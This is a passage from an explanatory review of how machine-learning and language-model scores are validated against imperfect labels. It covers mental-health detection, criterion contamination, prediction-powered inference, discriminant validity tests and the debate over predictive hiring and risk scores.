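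The reference measure was a clinical diagnosis. The team recruited 88 patients with schizophrenia and 55 healthy volunteers, who shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. It trained a fourth model on data from most of these participants and tested all four models on the remaining 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers.

| Training label | AUROC on the model's own kind of label | AUROC on clinical diagnoses | Accuracy on clinical diagnoses |
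|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 21% |
| Reports a diagnosis on Twitter | 0.80 | 0.38 | 48% |
| Reports a diagnosis that psychiatrists found genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 55% |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 76% |

The model with the best results on its own label was the worst at distinguishing patients from healthy people. Its AUROC was 0.20, meaning it scored the healthy person above the patient in 80% of pairs. Classifying all 29 people as patients would have been 69% accurate, which is better than any of the three models trained on Twitter labels.

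The first model probably failed because it had learned to recognise people who discuss mental health in public. Terms such as "mental health" and "stigma" raised its score, and swear words lowered it. Followers of a support organisation include carers, professionals and charities, who often write about illness. The patients rarely used the terms that raised the score, and one whom the model missed swore a lot.

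The labels may not be the only cause of the drop. The first three models learned from tweets, but 99% of the posts from patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. The fourth model had the advantage of training on the same mixture. A test on tweets alone would separate the effect of the label from that of the platform, but only 15 patients and 23 healthy volunteers supplied tweets. With 29 test cases, chance could also move an AUROC by about 0.23 in either direction, so 0.38 and 0.51 are compatible with guessing, but 0.20 is clearly worse.

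### When the reference measure is not independent

A comparison with a good measure can still mislead if the model's input already contains the answer. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, demonstrated this with 110 people recruited at a university. Each person first gave a life-history interview, with broad questions about subjects such as work, relationships and health. They then answered ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression, and their depression score was the number of symptoms present.

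Three language models estimated this score from transcripts. Their estimates correlated with it at 0.88 to 0.90 when based on the symptom interview, and at 0.56 to 0.63 when based on the life history. But the symptom interview contains the answers that determine the score, so a model could do well by counting the yes answers. This is criterion contamination, which also occurred when staff diagnosed patients after seeing the same test results that psychologists later judged. Li and colleagues call such comparisons "mirror" evaluations and treat them as tests of reliability, because they measure how closely a second rater agrees with the first.

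The participants had also completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. The models' estimates from the symptom interview correlated 0.50 to 0.54 with it, and those from the life history correlated 0.49 to 0.55, so the symptom interview no longer had an advantage. This is expected, because the interview score itself correlated only 0.58 with the questionnaire, and a model that copied the score perfectly would have had the same correlation.

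Estimates based on the life histories matched the questionnaire more closely than their agreement with the interview score would suggest. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with the interview score, which had a correlation of 0.58 with the questionnaire. If the estimates were related to the questionnaire only through the interview score, their correlation with the questionnaire should have been about 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33, but it was 0.55. The life histories may contain information about depression that the interview's ten yes-or-no answers leave out. However, the models received the questionnaire's items for this comparison, which may have helped them.

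The questionnaire can't expose errors it shares with the interview. For example, a person who hides symptoms from an interviewer may hide them on a form too. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) adds that some people lack insight into their symptoms or tend to agree with any statement, and that depression questionnaires may partly measure anxiety or general distress. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models' estimates also had moderate to strong correlations with anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Agreement with the PHQ-9 therefore doesn't show whether the models detected depression specifically or distress in general.

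A model can also agree with a depression questionnaire by using cues to something other than depression. Women are diagnosed with depression more often than men, so a model that infers gender from someone's writing can use it to predict depression. In *From prediction to measurement*, Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues compare this to a depression questionnaire that includes gender as an item. They propose training a model in one setting and testing it in another, where some misleading cues will no longer work.

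Researchers tested whether models transferred between settings, using texts from 601 outpatients at a German clinic, 500 online participants and 80 Reddit users. Models transferred only when they had learned from texts in which people described their symptoms of depression or worry. As a benchmark, the researchers scored each text by its similarity in meaning to the items of a depression questionnaire, a method that required no training on labels. But a model that relies on gender could pass the transfer test if women score higher on depression in every setting.

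### Checking one imperfect label against others

If every available label is flawed, a developer can train a model on one label and test it on the others, as Obermeyer's team did with costs and illnesses. Guerdan and colleagues call this *outcome cross-validation*. For example, a child welfare agency must decide whether to investigate a report of abuse. Its records may show whether it confirmed the report, placed the child in foster care, or received another report about the family, and hospital records may show injuries. If a model trained on foster placements also predicts hospital admissions, it is more likely to have learned something about danger to children than if it predicts only placements.

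This test misses errors that the labels share. Repeat reports and confirmed reports both depend partly on how closely teachers, neighbours and officials watch a family, so a model could predict both by identifying closely watched families. Hospital admissions are a more useful check because they depend less on the agency.

Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of bias in the outcomes that models predict. The first is *outcome measurement error*, where the label differs systematically from the construct. For example, foster placement is an imperfect label for maltreatment because agencies miss some mistreated children and remove other children from their homes for reasons besides maltreatment.

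The other four arise when past decisions affect the outcome or determine who has a recorded outcome:

- *Intervention effects*: a decision changes what happens next. Suppose an investigation and the support that follows reduce a family's risk of serious harm from 60% to 20%. A model trained on the records learns that similar families have a 20% risk. If the agency then leaves such a family alone, the risk is 60%.
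- *Selective labels*: the outcome is visible for only some cases. The agency learns whether an investigation would have led to a foster placement only if it investigates.
- *Selection bias*: past decisions favoured some groups. If staff investigated most reports from one district and few from another, the model will have learned mainly from the first district and may work poorly in the second.
- *Confounding*: something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A caller may have sounded frightened, which persuaded staff to investigate and was also a sign of real danger. Investigated families were then at greater risk than other families with the same records, so a model trained on them will overestimate the risk to the others.

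Outcome cross-validation can miss these four problems. Foster placements and confirmed reports both come from investigated families, so a model may predict both accurately and still be wrong about families the agency never investigated.

Developers can also simulate data with a known bias and see whether their method recovers the truth. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design such simulations around the problem their method addresses. Success in such a simulation is weak evidence that the method will work on a real dataset with a different bias.

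A second measure can sometimes show how large a bias is. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* gives the example of official disaster loss records, which depend on how well local authorities collect data. The method first estimates the underlying severity of each event from measurements that don't have this problem, such as sensor readings. It then looks for a hidden factor that explains why recorded losses differ between equally severe events, and compares records with and without this factor. If recorded losses from similar storms are $12 million in one group of counties and $9 million in the other, the estimated bias is $3 million.

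If the groups really differ in a way that the sensors can't detect, the method would wrongly count that difference as bias. For example, if the first group of counties had more expensive buildings, its losses might really have been $3 million higher. The method also assumes that some records are unbiased and, in its basic form, that the bias is the same size wherever it occurs.

### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong outcome

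A developer who has no better label can still check whether a model mainly predicts something it should not. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, the statistician Amanda Coston gives a statistical test of discriminant validity for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The developer first chooses one or more acceptable outcomes and an unacceptable one. For a law school admissions model, the acceptable outcomes might be good first-year grades, good final grades and passing the bar exam, and the unacceptable one might be race. For a depression test, the unacceptable outcome could be chronic pain, because it needs different treatment.

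The next step is to calibrate the score separately to each outcome. On data set aside for this purpose, the developer finds the numbers *a* and *b* that make this formula fit the outcome best:

probability of the outcome = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × score + *b*))

A model trained to predict above-average grades gives many students scores near 50%. In Coston's law school data, 93% of students were white, so the raw scores would look like poor predictions of race even if they perfectly separated white students from others.

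The developer then uses new cases to calculate the loss for each person and outcome. If there is one acceptable outcome, a standard statistical test shows whether the unacceptable outcome tends to have the higher loss. If there are several, the developer ranks each person's losses from the best-predicted outcome to the worst. With four outcomes that the score predicts equally well, the unacceptable outcome's average rank should be about 2.5. To test whether a higher average could be due to chance, the developer repeatedly shuffles each person's losses among the four outcomes.

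A model passes if it predicts the acceptable outcomes significantly better than the unacceptable one. Failure is inconclusive, because the model may be invalid or the sample may be too small. Coston therefore recommends collecting more data after a failure, and reconsidering the choice of label if the model fails again.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicted first-year grades from college grades and admission test scores. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 46% of students and the best-predicted for 2%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, trained to hide information about race, also failed, although its scores correlated only 0.10 with race, against 0.39 for the first. Both models would have passed without the calibration step, and Coston concludes that calibration revealed information about race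 in the scores.

The second model may have failed for a simpler reason. Suppose a score contains no information. After calibration, it gives every student a 93% chance of being white and about a 50% chance of above-average grades. The log loss is then 0.07 for a white student's race and 0.69 for anyone's grades. Race appears better predicted than grades for the 93% of students who are white, so even this useless score fails the test. Calibration puts the outcomes on a common scale, but an outcome that is easy to guess still tends to have a lower loss.

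The AUROC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. For the first model, the AUROC was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades. This confirms that the model's scores contain more information about race than about the grades it was trained to predict. The AUROC for gender was 0.50, which is chance level and supports the model's pass on gender.

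Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest as the acceptable outcome. The test did not show that the scores predict re-arrest better than they predict whether a defendant is under 25 or Black. The result for race narrowly missed the threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 against a maximum of 0.025. The failure for age may again partly reflect how easy it is to guess whether a defendant is under 25, since only 31% were, even among the quarter of defendants with the highest scores. The AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race.

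Passing this test would not have shown that COMPAS measures crime. Coston points out that a model can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor proxy for offending. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail. The test detects only the wrong outcomes that a developer thinks of, so a hiring model that rewards charm could pass when tested against gender, race and age.

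*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking whether a text-based score adds anything to simple features such as length and topic, and whether it correctly ranks documents that experts agree are high or low on the construct. It also proposes rewriting a text to remove the construct while keeping everything else, then comparing the scores. If a paper scores 0.7 for novelty and a version without its new ideas scores 0.6, only 0.1 of the score reflects novelty. If the rewriting also changes the style, the difference includes the effect of style.

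### Correcting averages with a small checked sample

Shani and Stade suggest that researchers who use a proxy for mental illness compare it with a clinical measure in at least some participants. Such a sample can also correct certain results for everyone else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a few correct labels with many predictions. For an average, the formula is:

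corrected average = average prediction for everyone + (average correct label in the checked sample − average prediction in the checked sample)

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cancer patients and a model that learned to predict depression from recorded diagnoses. The model's average prediction for all 10,000 is 12%. Psychologists interview 400 randomly chosen patients and find that 20% are depressed, while the model's average prediction for the same 400 is 11%. The model's average is therefore 9 percentage points too low in the sample, and adding those 9 points to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 21% for the hospital.

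The interviews alone would give an estimate of 20%, with a margin of error of about 3.9 points. If the model's errors for individual patients have a standard deviation of 0.34, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 3.4 points. The hospital would need about 550 interviews to get the same precision without the model. Better predictions would reduce the margin further.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model. The method also works for medians and regression coefficients, so researchers can use it to correct an estimated effect. For example, if a counselling programme teaches patients to talk about their feelings, the model might detect more depression among them even if they are no more depressed than other patients. Interviews with some patients inside and outside the programme would show how much the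 model's error differs between the two groups.

The method doesn't correct individual scores. Suppose half of the patients are quiet and half are talkative, and the model underestimates risk by 18 points for the quiet patients but is right about the talkative ones. Adding the average error of 9 points to every score would leave the quiet patients' scores 9 points too low and make the talkative patients' scores 9 points too high. The model would still rank the patients in the same order and miss the same ones.

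If predictions are poor, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the checked sample alone. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, therefore automatically sets how much weight the predictions get. In the hospital example, full weight gives 21%, no weight gives 20%, and half weight gives 20.5%. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) covers cases where the developer has no existing model and must train one on the checked sample. A model usually makes smaller errors on its training cases, so measuring its errors on those cases would make the correction too small. The method instead trains several models on different parts of the sample and measures each model's errors on cases it has not seen.

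*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many correct labels a study needs. Researchers who treat predictions as correct labels will plan samples that are too small. If the predictions contain no useful information, the formulas give the same number that a study without a model would need.

### When the checked sample is unrepresentative

The correction fails if the model's errors in the checked sample differ from its errors elsewhere. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta, where a team wanted to know the share of accounts on a messaging platform involved in scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but the labelled accounts came from a review queue that contained far too many suspicious accounts to be representative. Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential data but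 kept their relative sizes.

Experts found scams in 31.9% of the labelled accounts. Weighting these accounts to resemble the whole platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%. One of the proxies, a larger set of human reviews, gave an estimate of 13.9%, which prediction-powered inference lowered only to 10.7%. The correction removed the proxy's average error in the review queue, which differed from its average error on the platform. The 3.0% estimate is also uncertain because the weighting relied heavily on a few accounts.

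The team also tested two language-model classifiers. After weighting, none of the three proxies detected more than about a third of scams, so the team rejected them all. Darmon and colleagues recommend checking first whether the sample is representative, then how well the proxy works for individual cases, and only then correcting the average. They also proved that correcting a proxy whose average is already right makes the estimate worse, because the correction adds random error from the checked sample. If a proxy ranks cases poorly, adjusting its scores cannot fix this, so the developer needs a new proxy or a retrained model.

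A proxy can be inaccurate for individuals and still be useful for averages. Another Meta team needed to know how product changes affected losses from unpaid bills, which take at least 60 days to become clear. Its model's predictions for individual cases were too noisy to pass the usual checks. But across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the actual effects, and 23 of the 27 predictions had the right direction. The team now uses the predictions to decide whether a change helps or harms, and waits for the real payments when it needs to know the size of the effect.

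## What a model's score can be taken to mean

Whether a score is good enough depends on its use, as Meta's forecasts of unpaid bills illustrate. Researchers disagree about whether what the score measures also matters.

Suppose a vendor's report on a job applicant contains the line "predicted conscientiousness 0.8". The vendor trained its model on interviewers' ratings of recorded interviews, and 0.8 means the applicant scored higher than 80% of applicants. The scores correlate 0.42 with held-out ratings, as Hickman and colleagues found for this trait. An employer might use the score to rank applicants, a researcher might use thousands of them to study a population, and a careers website might show the score to the person it describes.

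### Prediction as the only requirement

In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. On this predictive view, an employer only needs to know whether high scorers do better in the job. Suppose the scores correlate 0.24 with performance, as the averaged competency scores did in HireVue's study. If the employer hires the top fifth, those hired will on average perform about a third of a standard deviation better than the average applicant would have, whether the score reflects conscientiousness, fluency or microphone quality.

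*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a modern version of this view, in which Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy decisions are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. That decision needs only a forecast of rain, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026), which is otherwise critical of such scores, accepts prediction alone for clearly specified outcomes such as machine failure or customer demand.

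The employer still has to measure the outcome, and supervisors may favor fluent talkers in their ratings, as interviewers do. The predictive view is strongest where the employer can observe what it cares about, such as whether a flight attendant stays for a year. It is weaker for tutors, because students' ratings of their teachers are often biased.

The view is also less useful to the researcher and the website. The researcher can't tell from a correlation between the scores and pay whether conscientiousness raises pay. The website could report that people with similar scores tend to stay longer in sales jobs, but this is a forecast, not a description of character.

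### The trait as a cause of the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), argue that a test of a trait is valid only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation between the trait and the scores is not enough. Borsboom points out that height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but nobody would say that a bathroom scale measures height.

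This causal view explains why some accurate predictions are not measurements. If the same genes shaped both faces and personality, a photograph could predict conscientiousness even if conscientiousness had no effect on the face. A model that predicts depression from gender has the same problem, because depression does not affect a person's gender.

But the two conditions seem too easy to meet. Being taller makes people heavier, so differences in height cause some of the differences in bathroom scale readings, yet the scale doesn't measure height. Conscientious applicants may likewise prepare better answers, which would give the trait some effect on the vendor's score even if verbal ability mattered far more. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, defend a causal account that requires the effect to be sufficiently strong. They expect this to be extremely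 hard to establish for psychological traits, and suggest starting with theories that define causes by what happens when someone intervenes. For example, one could coach applicants in fluent speech. If this raises the vendor's score a lot but leaves their work habits unchanged, the score mostly measures something other than conscientiousness.

Higgins and colleagues also distinguish whether a procedure can give valid measurements from whether a particular result is valid. This distinction matters most to the careers website, because a procedure that works for most people can still fail for someone with a poor connection or someone answering in a second language.

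The causal view can be stricter than an employer needs, since a score can help select good workers without measuring a trait. Higgins and colleagues use the word "validity" only for measurement, so they would judge such a prediction by other standards.

### Validity as an argument for a particular use

The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane held that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by American professional associations, similarly describe validation as building and evaluating arguments for and against the intended interpretation of scores "and their relevance to the proposed use" (quoted in Anglin).

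Anglin summarises Kane's procedure in five steps, which the vendor could apply as follows:

1. State the proposed interpretation. Here, it is that an applicant with a score of 0.8 is more conscientious than most and will therefore do better work.
2. List the assumptions. Interviewers must be able to recognise conscientiousness, the model must preserve what they recognised, the model must work for these applicants and questions, and conscientious people must do better in this job.
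3. Collect the evidence for and against each assumption.
4. Examine the weakest assumption most closely. This is probably the first, because Hickman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness and self-reports.
5. Revise the argument or the interpretation. Without better evidence, the vendor should say that the applicant "resembles people whom interviewers rated conscientious".

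This approach explains how the same score can be acceptable for one use and misleading for another. It has no clear stopping point, though, and a vendor can always make a plausible argument that omits the most damaging assumption. Anglin considers it more comprehensive than a checklist of known threats, but chose a checklist for education researchers because a full argument is hard to construct.

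*The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* identifies four steps at which an inference from digital records can fail. The record may miss relevant behaviour, the model's inputs may omit part of the record, the label may differ from the construct, and users may read too much into the output. For example, an employee may answer messages slowly because of low motivation, or because of illness, a heavy workload or a different time zone.

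The article also describes an "invasive proxy paradox". A company that reads its employees' messages to predict their answers to an engagement questionnaire collects far more private information than the questionnaire does, but its score still depends on the questionnaire for its meaning. The article therefore treats three questions separately: whether a system can produce a score, whether the evidence supports reading it as a measure of the trait, and whether the organisation is entitled to collect and use it.

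Ramminger and Jacobs, in *Primacy of theory* (2024), note that Borsboom's team differs from Cronbach and Meehl but, like them, treats validity as a criterion for successful measurement. Messick and Kane use "validity" more broadly, so part of the dispute is about terminology. A vendor could satisfy both sides by using a trait's name only when there is evidence that the trait strongly affects the score, and by supporting every other claim with evidence for the particular use.

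### Wording the claim

The table shows what the vendor's evidence supports now, and what further evidence would allow it to say.

| Use | Claim that held-out ratings support | Further evidence | Claim that this evidence could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants | "This applicant resembles people whom interviewers rated conscientious." | Later performance in the same job, judged by people who have not seen the scores | "Applicants with higher scores have performed better in this job, on average." |
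| Studying a population | "Predicted interviewer ratings are higher in this group." | A reference measure of conscientiousness for a random sample of each group | "This group is more conscientious on average." |
| Telling people about themselves | "You spoke like people whom interviewers rated conscientious." | Agreement with questionnaires, friends' ratings and later behaviour, and a weak relation to verbal ability | "You are probably more conscientious than average." |

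A score for one person also needs a margin of error. If scores and ratings follow normal distributions and correlate 0.42, an applicant with a score of 0.8 has about a 65% chance of an above-average rating from interviewers, and the rating could plausibly fall between the 8th and the 98th percentile. If the score correlates only 0.10 with self-reports, the applicant has a 53% chance of reporting above-average conscientiousness.

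The vendor should also say who supplied the ratings, on what scale and for which questions. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every "ground truth" through choices like these, so a model is reliable only in a particular context. In one example, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. After the researchers merged these into five types, a new model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say neither set of labels is right in itself, because mission planners choosing a landing site may need distinctions that the five types omit.

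### Predicted scores as research variables

Researchers often use a model's scores as if they were direct observations. Knox, Lucas and Cho (2022), in *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies*, reviewed 48 papers that used machine learning or similar methods and appeared in three leading political science journals from 2018 to 2020. In 33 of them, the researchers estimated a proxy to test a causal theory. The bias from treating a proxy as a direct observation depends on the proxy's role in the analysis.

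Suppose a researcher uses the vendor's scores to estimate the effect of conscientiousness on pay. If the score equals the trait plus unrelated noise with the same variance as the trait, a linear regression of pay on the score will estimate about half the true effect. A true gain of $2,000 a year for each one-point increase in the trait would appear as about $1,000.

Systematic error can instead make an effect appear where none exists. If the score partly reflects verbal ability, and verbal ability raises pay, the score and pay will be related even if conscientiousness makes no difference. The researcher can remove this false association by measuring and controlling for verbal ability. According to Knox and colleagues, a remaining positive association shows that conscientiousness raises pay, provided that the researcher has controlled for all common causes and that more conscientious people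 tend to have higher scores. But if pay affects the score, perhaps because well-paid people can afford speech coaching, the association doesn't show that conscientiousness raises pay. Finding no association is also inconclusive, because the score may measure conscientiousness too poorly to reveal a real effect.

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a time-management course makes people more conscientious. If the average error in the scores is zero both with and without the course, the errors make the estimated effect less precise but don't bias it. But if the course includes practice interviews, it may raise the scores without changing anyone's conscientiousness.

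The estimated effect can even have the wrong sign. Suppose ten people start at 50 on the true scale. The course lowers nine of them to 49 and raises one to 70, so the true average rises to 51.1. If the model scores every value above 52 as 52, the average score falls to 49.3. Knox and colleagues show that the sign is reliable under the stronger condition that the treatment moves the whole distribution of the trait in one direction.

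Scores also work poorly as controls. Suppose conscientious people are more likely to get a degree and also earn more, but the degree itself has no effect on pay. Controlling for true conscientiousness would remove the degree's apparent effect, but controlling for a noisy score removes only part of it. In a simple linear example where half the score's variance is noise, the false effect might fall only from 0.50 to 0.33.

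Better labels don't guarantee that a model's score reflects only the intended construct. One study that Knox and colleagues discuss estimated the political slant of television news from its similarity to partisan speeches in Congress. Such a measure could score rural news as Republican, because legislators from rural districts also talk about farm subsidies. Even if annotators avoided this error when labelling the training data, a model could still learn to use farming words as a shortcut.

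Standard errors are usually too small as well, because they leave out the uncertainty in the trained model. Knox and colleagues found that the vast majority of papers that analysed such proxies did not account for this. A sample with correct labels can help researchers estimate the size of an effect. If researchers have no such sample, Knox and colleagues recommend that they draw a diagram of everything that might affect the score, and claim at most the existence or direction of an effect, and only if the diagram supports it.

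### Decisions about individuals

The vendor could train its model on later job performance instead of interviewers' impressions, but this would raise a different objection. Wang and colleagues use the term *predictive optimization* for decisions about individuals that rely on machine-learning predictions of their future. The term doesn't cover a model trained on interviewers' ratings, because that model automates past judgments. In their view, such a model removes the inconsistency of human judgment but keeps all its other limitations.

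Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and examined eight systems in detail, including COMPAS and HireVue's hiring assessments. They looked for seven problems in each system. One is the mismatch between the label and the construct, which they consider more serious for decisions about individuals than for research on averages. The others are that:

- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision
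- the training data may not represent the people being judged
- many social outcomes are hard to predict
- errors may fall more heavily on some groups
- a proper appeals process would use up much of the time the system saves
- people change their behaviour to get better scores.

Kleinberg's umbrella example assumes that the right action is obvious once the prediction is known. Wang and colleagues found no real problem where this is true. A model may correctly predict that two students will drop out of school, but one is failing and could benefit from tutoring, while the other is moving to another city.

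A proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant could have changed patients' behaviour. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to receive one, which would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal was rejected.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify predictive optimization systems, instead of critics having to prove harm. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, they call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while in the published 2024 version they say it fails "on its own terms". Their evidence supports asking developers for more information, but it is uneven. For several systems, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence of most of the problems. They attribute these gaps partly to companies' secrecy.

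Supporters of predictive systems reply that human decisions rest on the same fallible judgments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is noisy, costly, biased and often arbitrary. An interviewer who mistakes fluency for conscientiousness will do so with or without a model. Rejecting the score because its labels are flawed would leave the decision to the people who produced those labels.

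Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should compare a predictive system with what an organisation would otherwise use, including simple rules. They cite a study of housing vouchers in which the existing priority categories reflected a loose mix of values, including traditional ideas about who deserves help. Predictive systems have had varying results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, but an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system found weak or no effects.

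Flawed labels alone are not a sufficient reason to reject a score. But a model applies the same error to everyone. An applicant who makes a poor impression on one interviewer can try another company, where the interviewer may look for something else. If many companies use the same vendor's model, the applicant may get the same low score from all of them.

As an alternative to a model or an interviewer, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, which chooses at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. This would suit the vendor's score, which can't reliably distinguish an applicant at 0.80 from one at 0.75. Wang and colleagues also accept that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. An employer could compare the options by randomly assigning vacancies to the score, to interviewers or to the lottery. A year later, observers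 who don't know how each person was chosen could assess the new employees' work.
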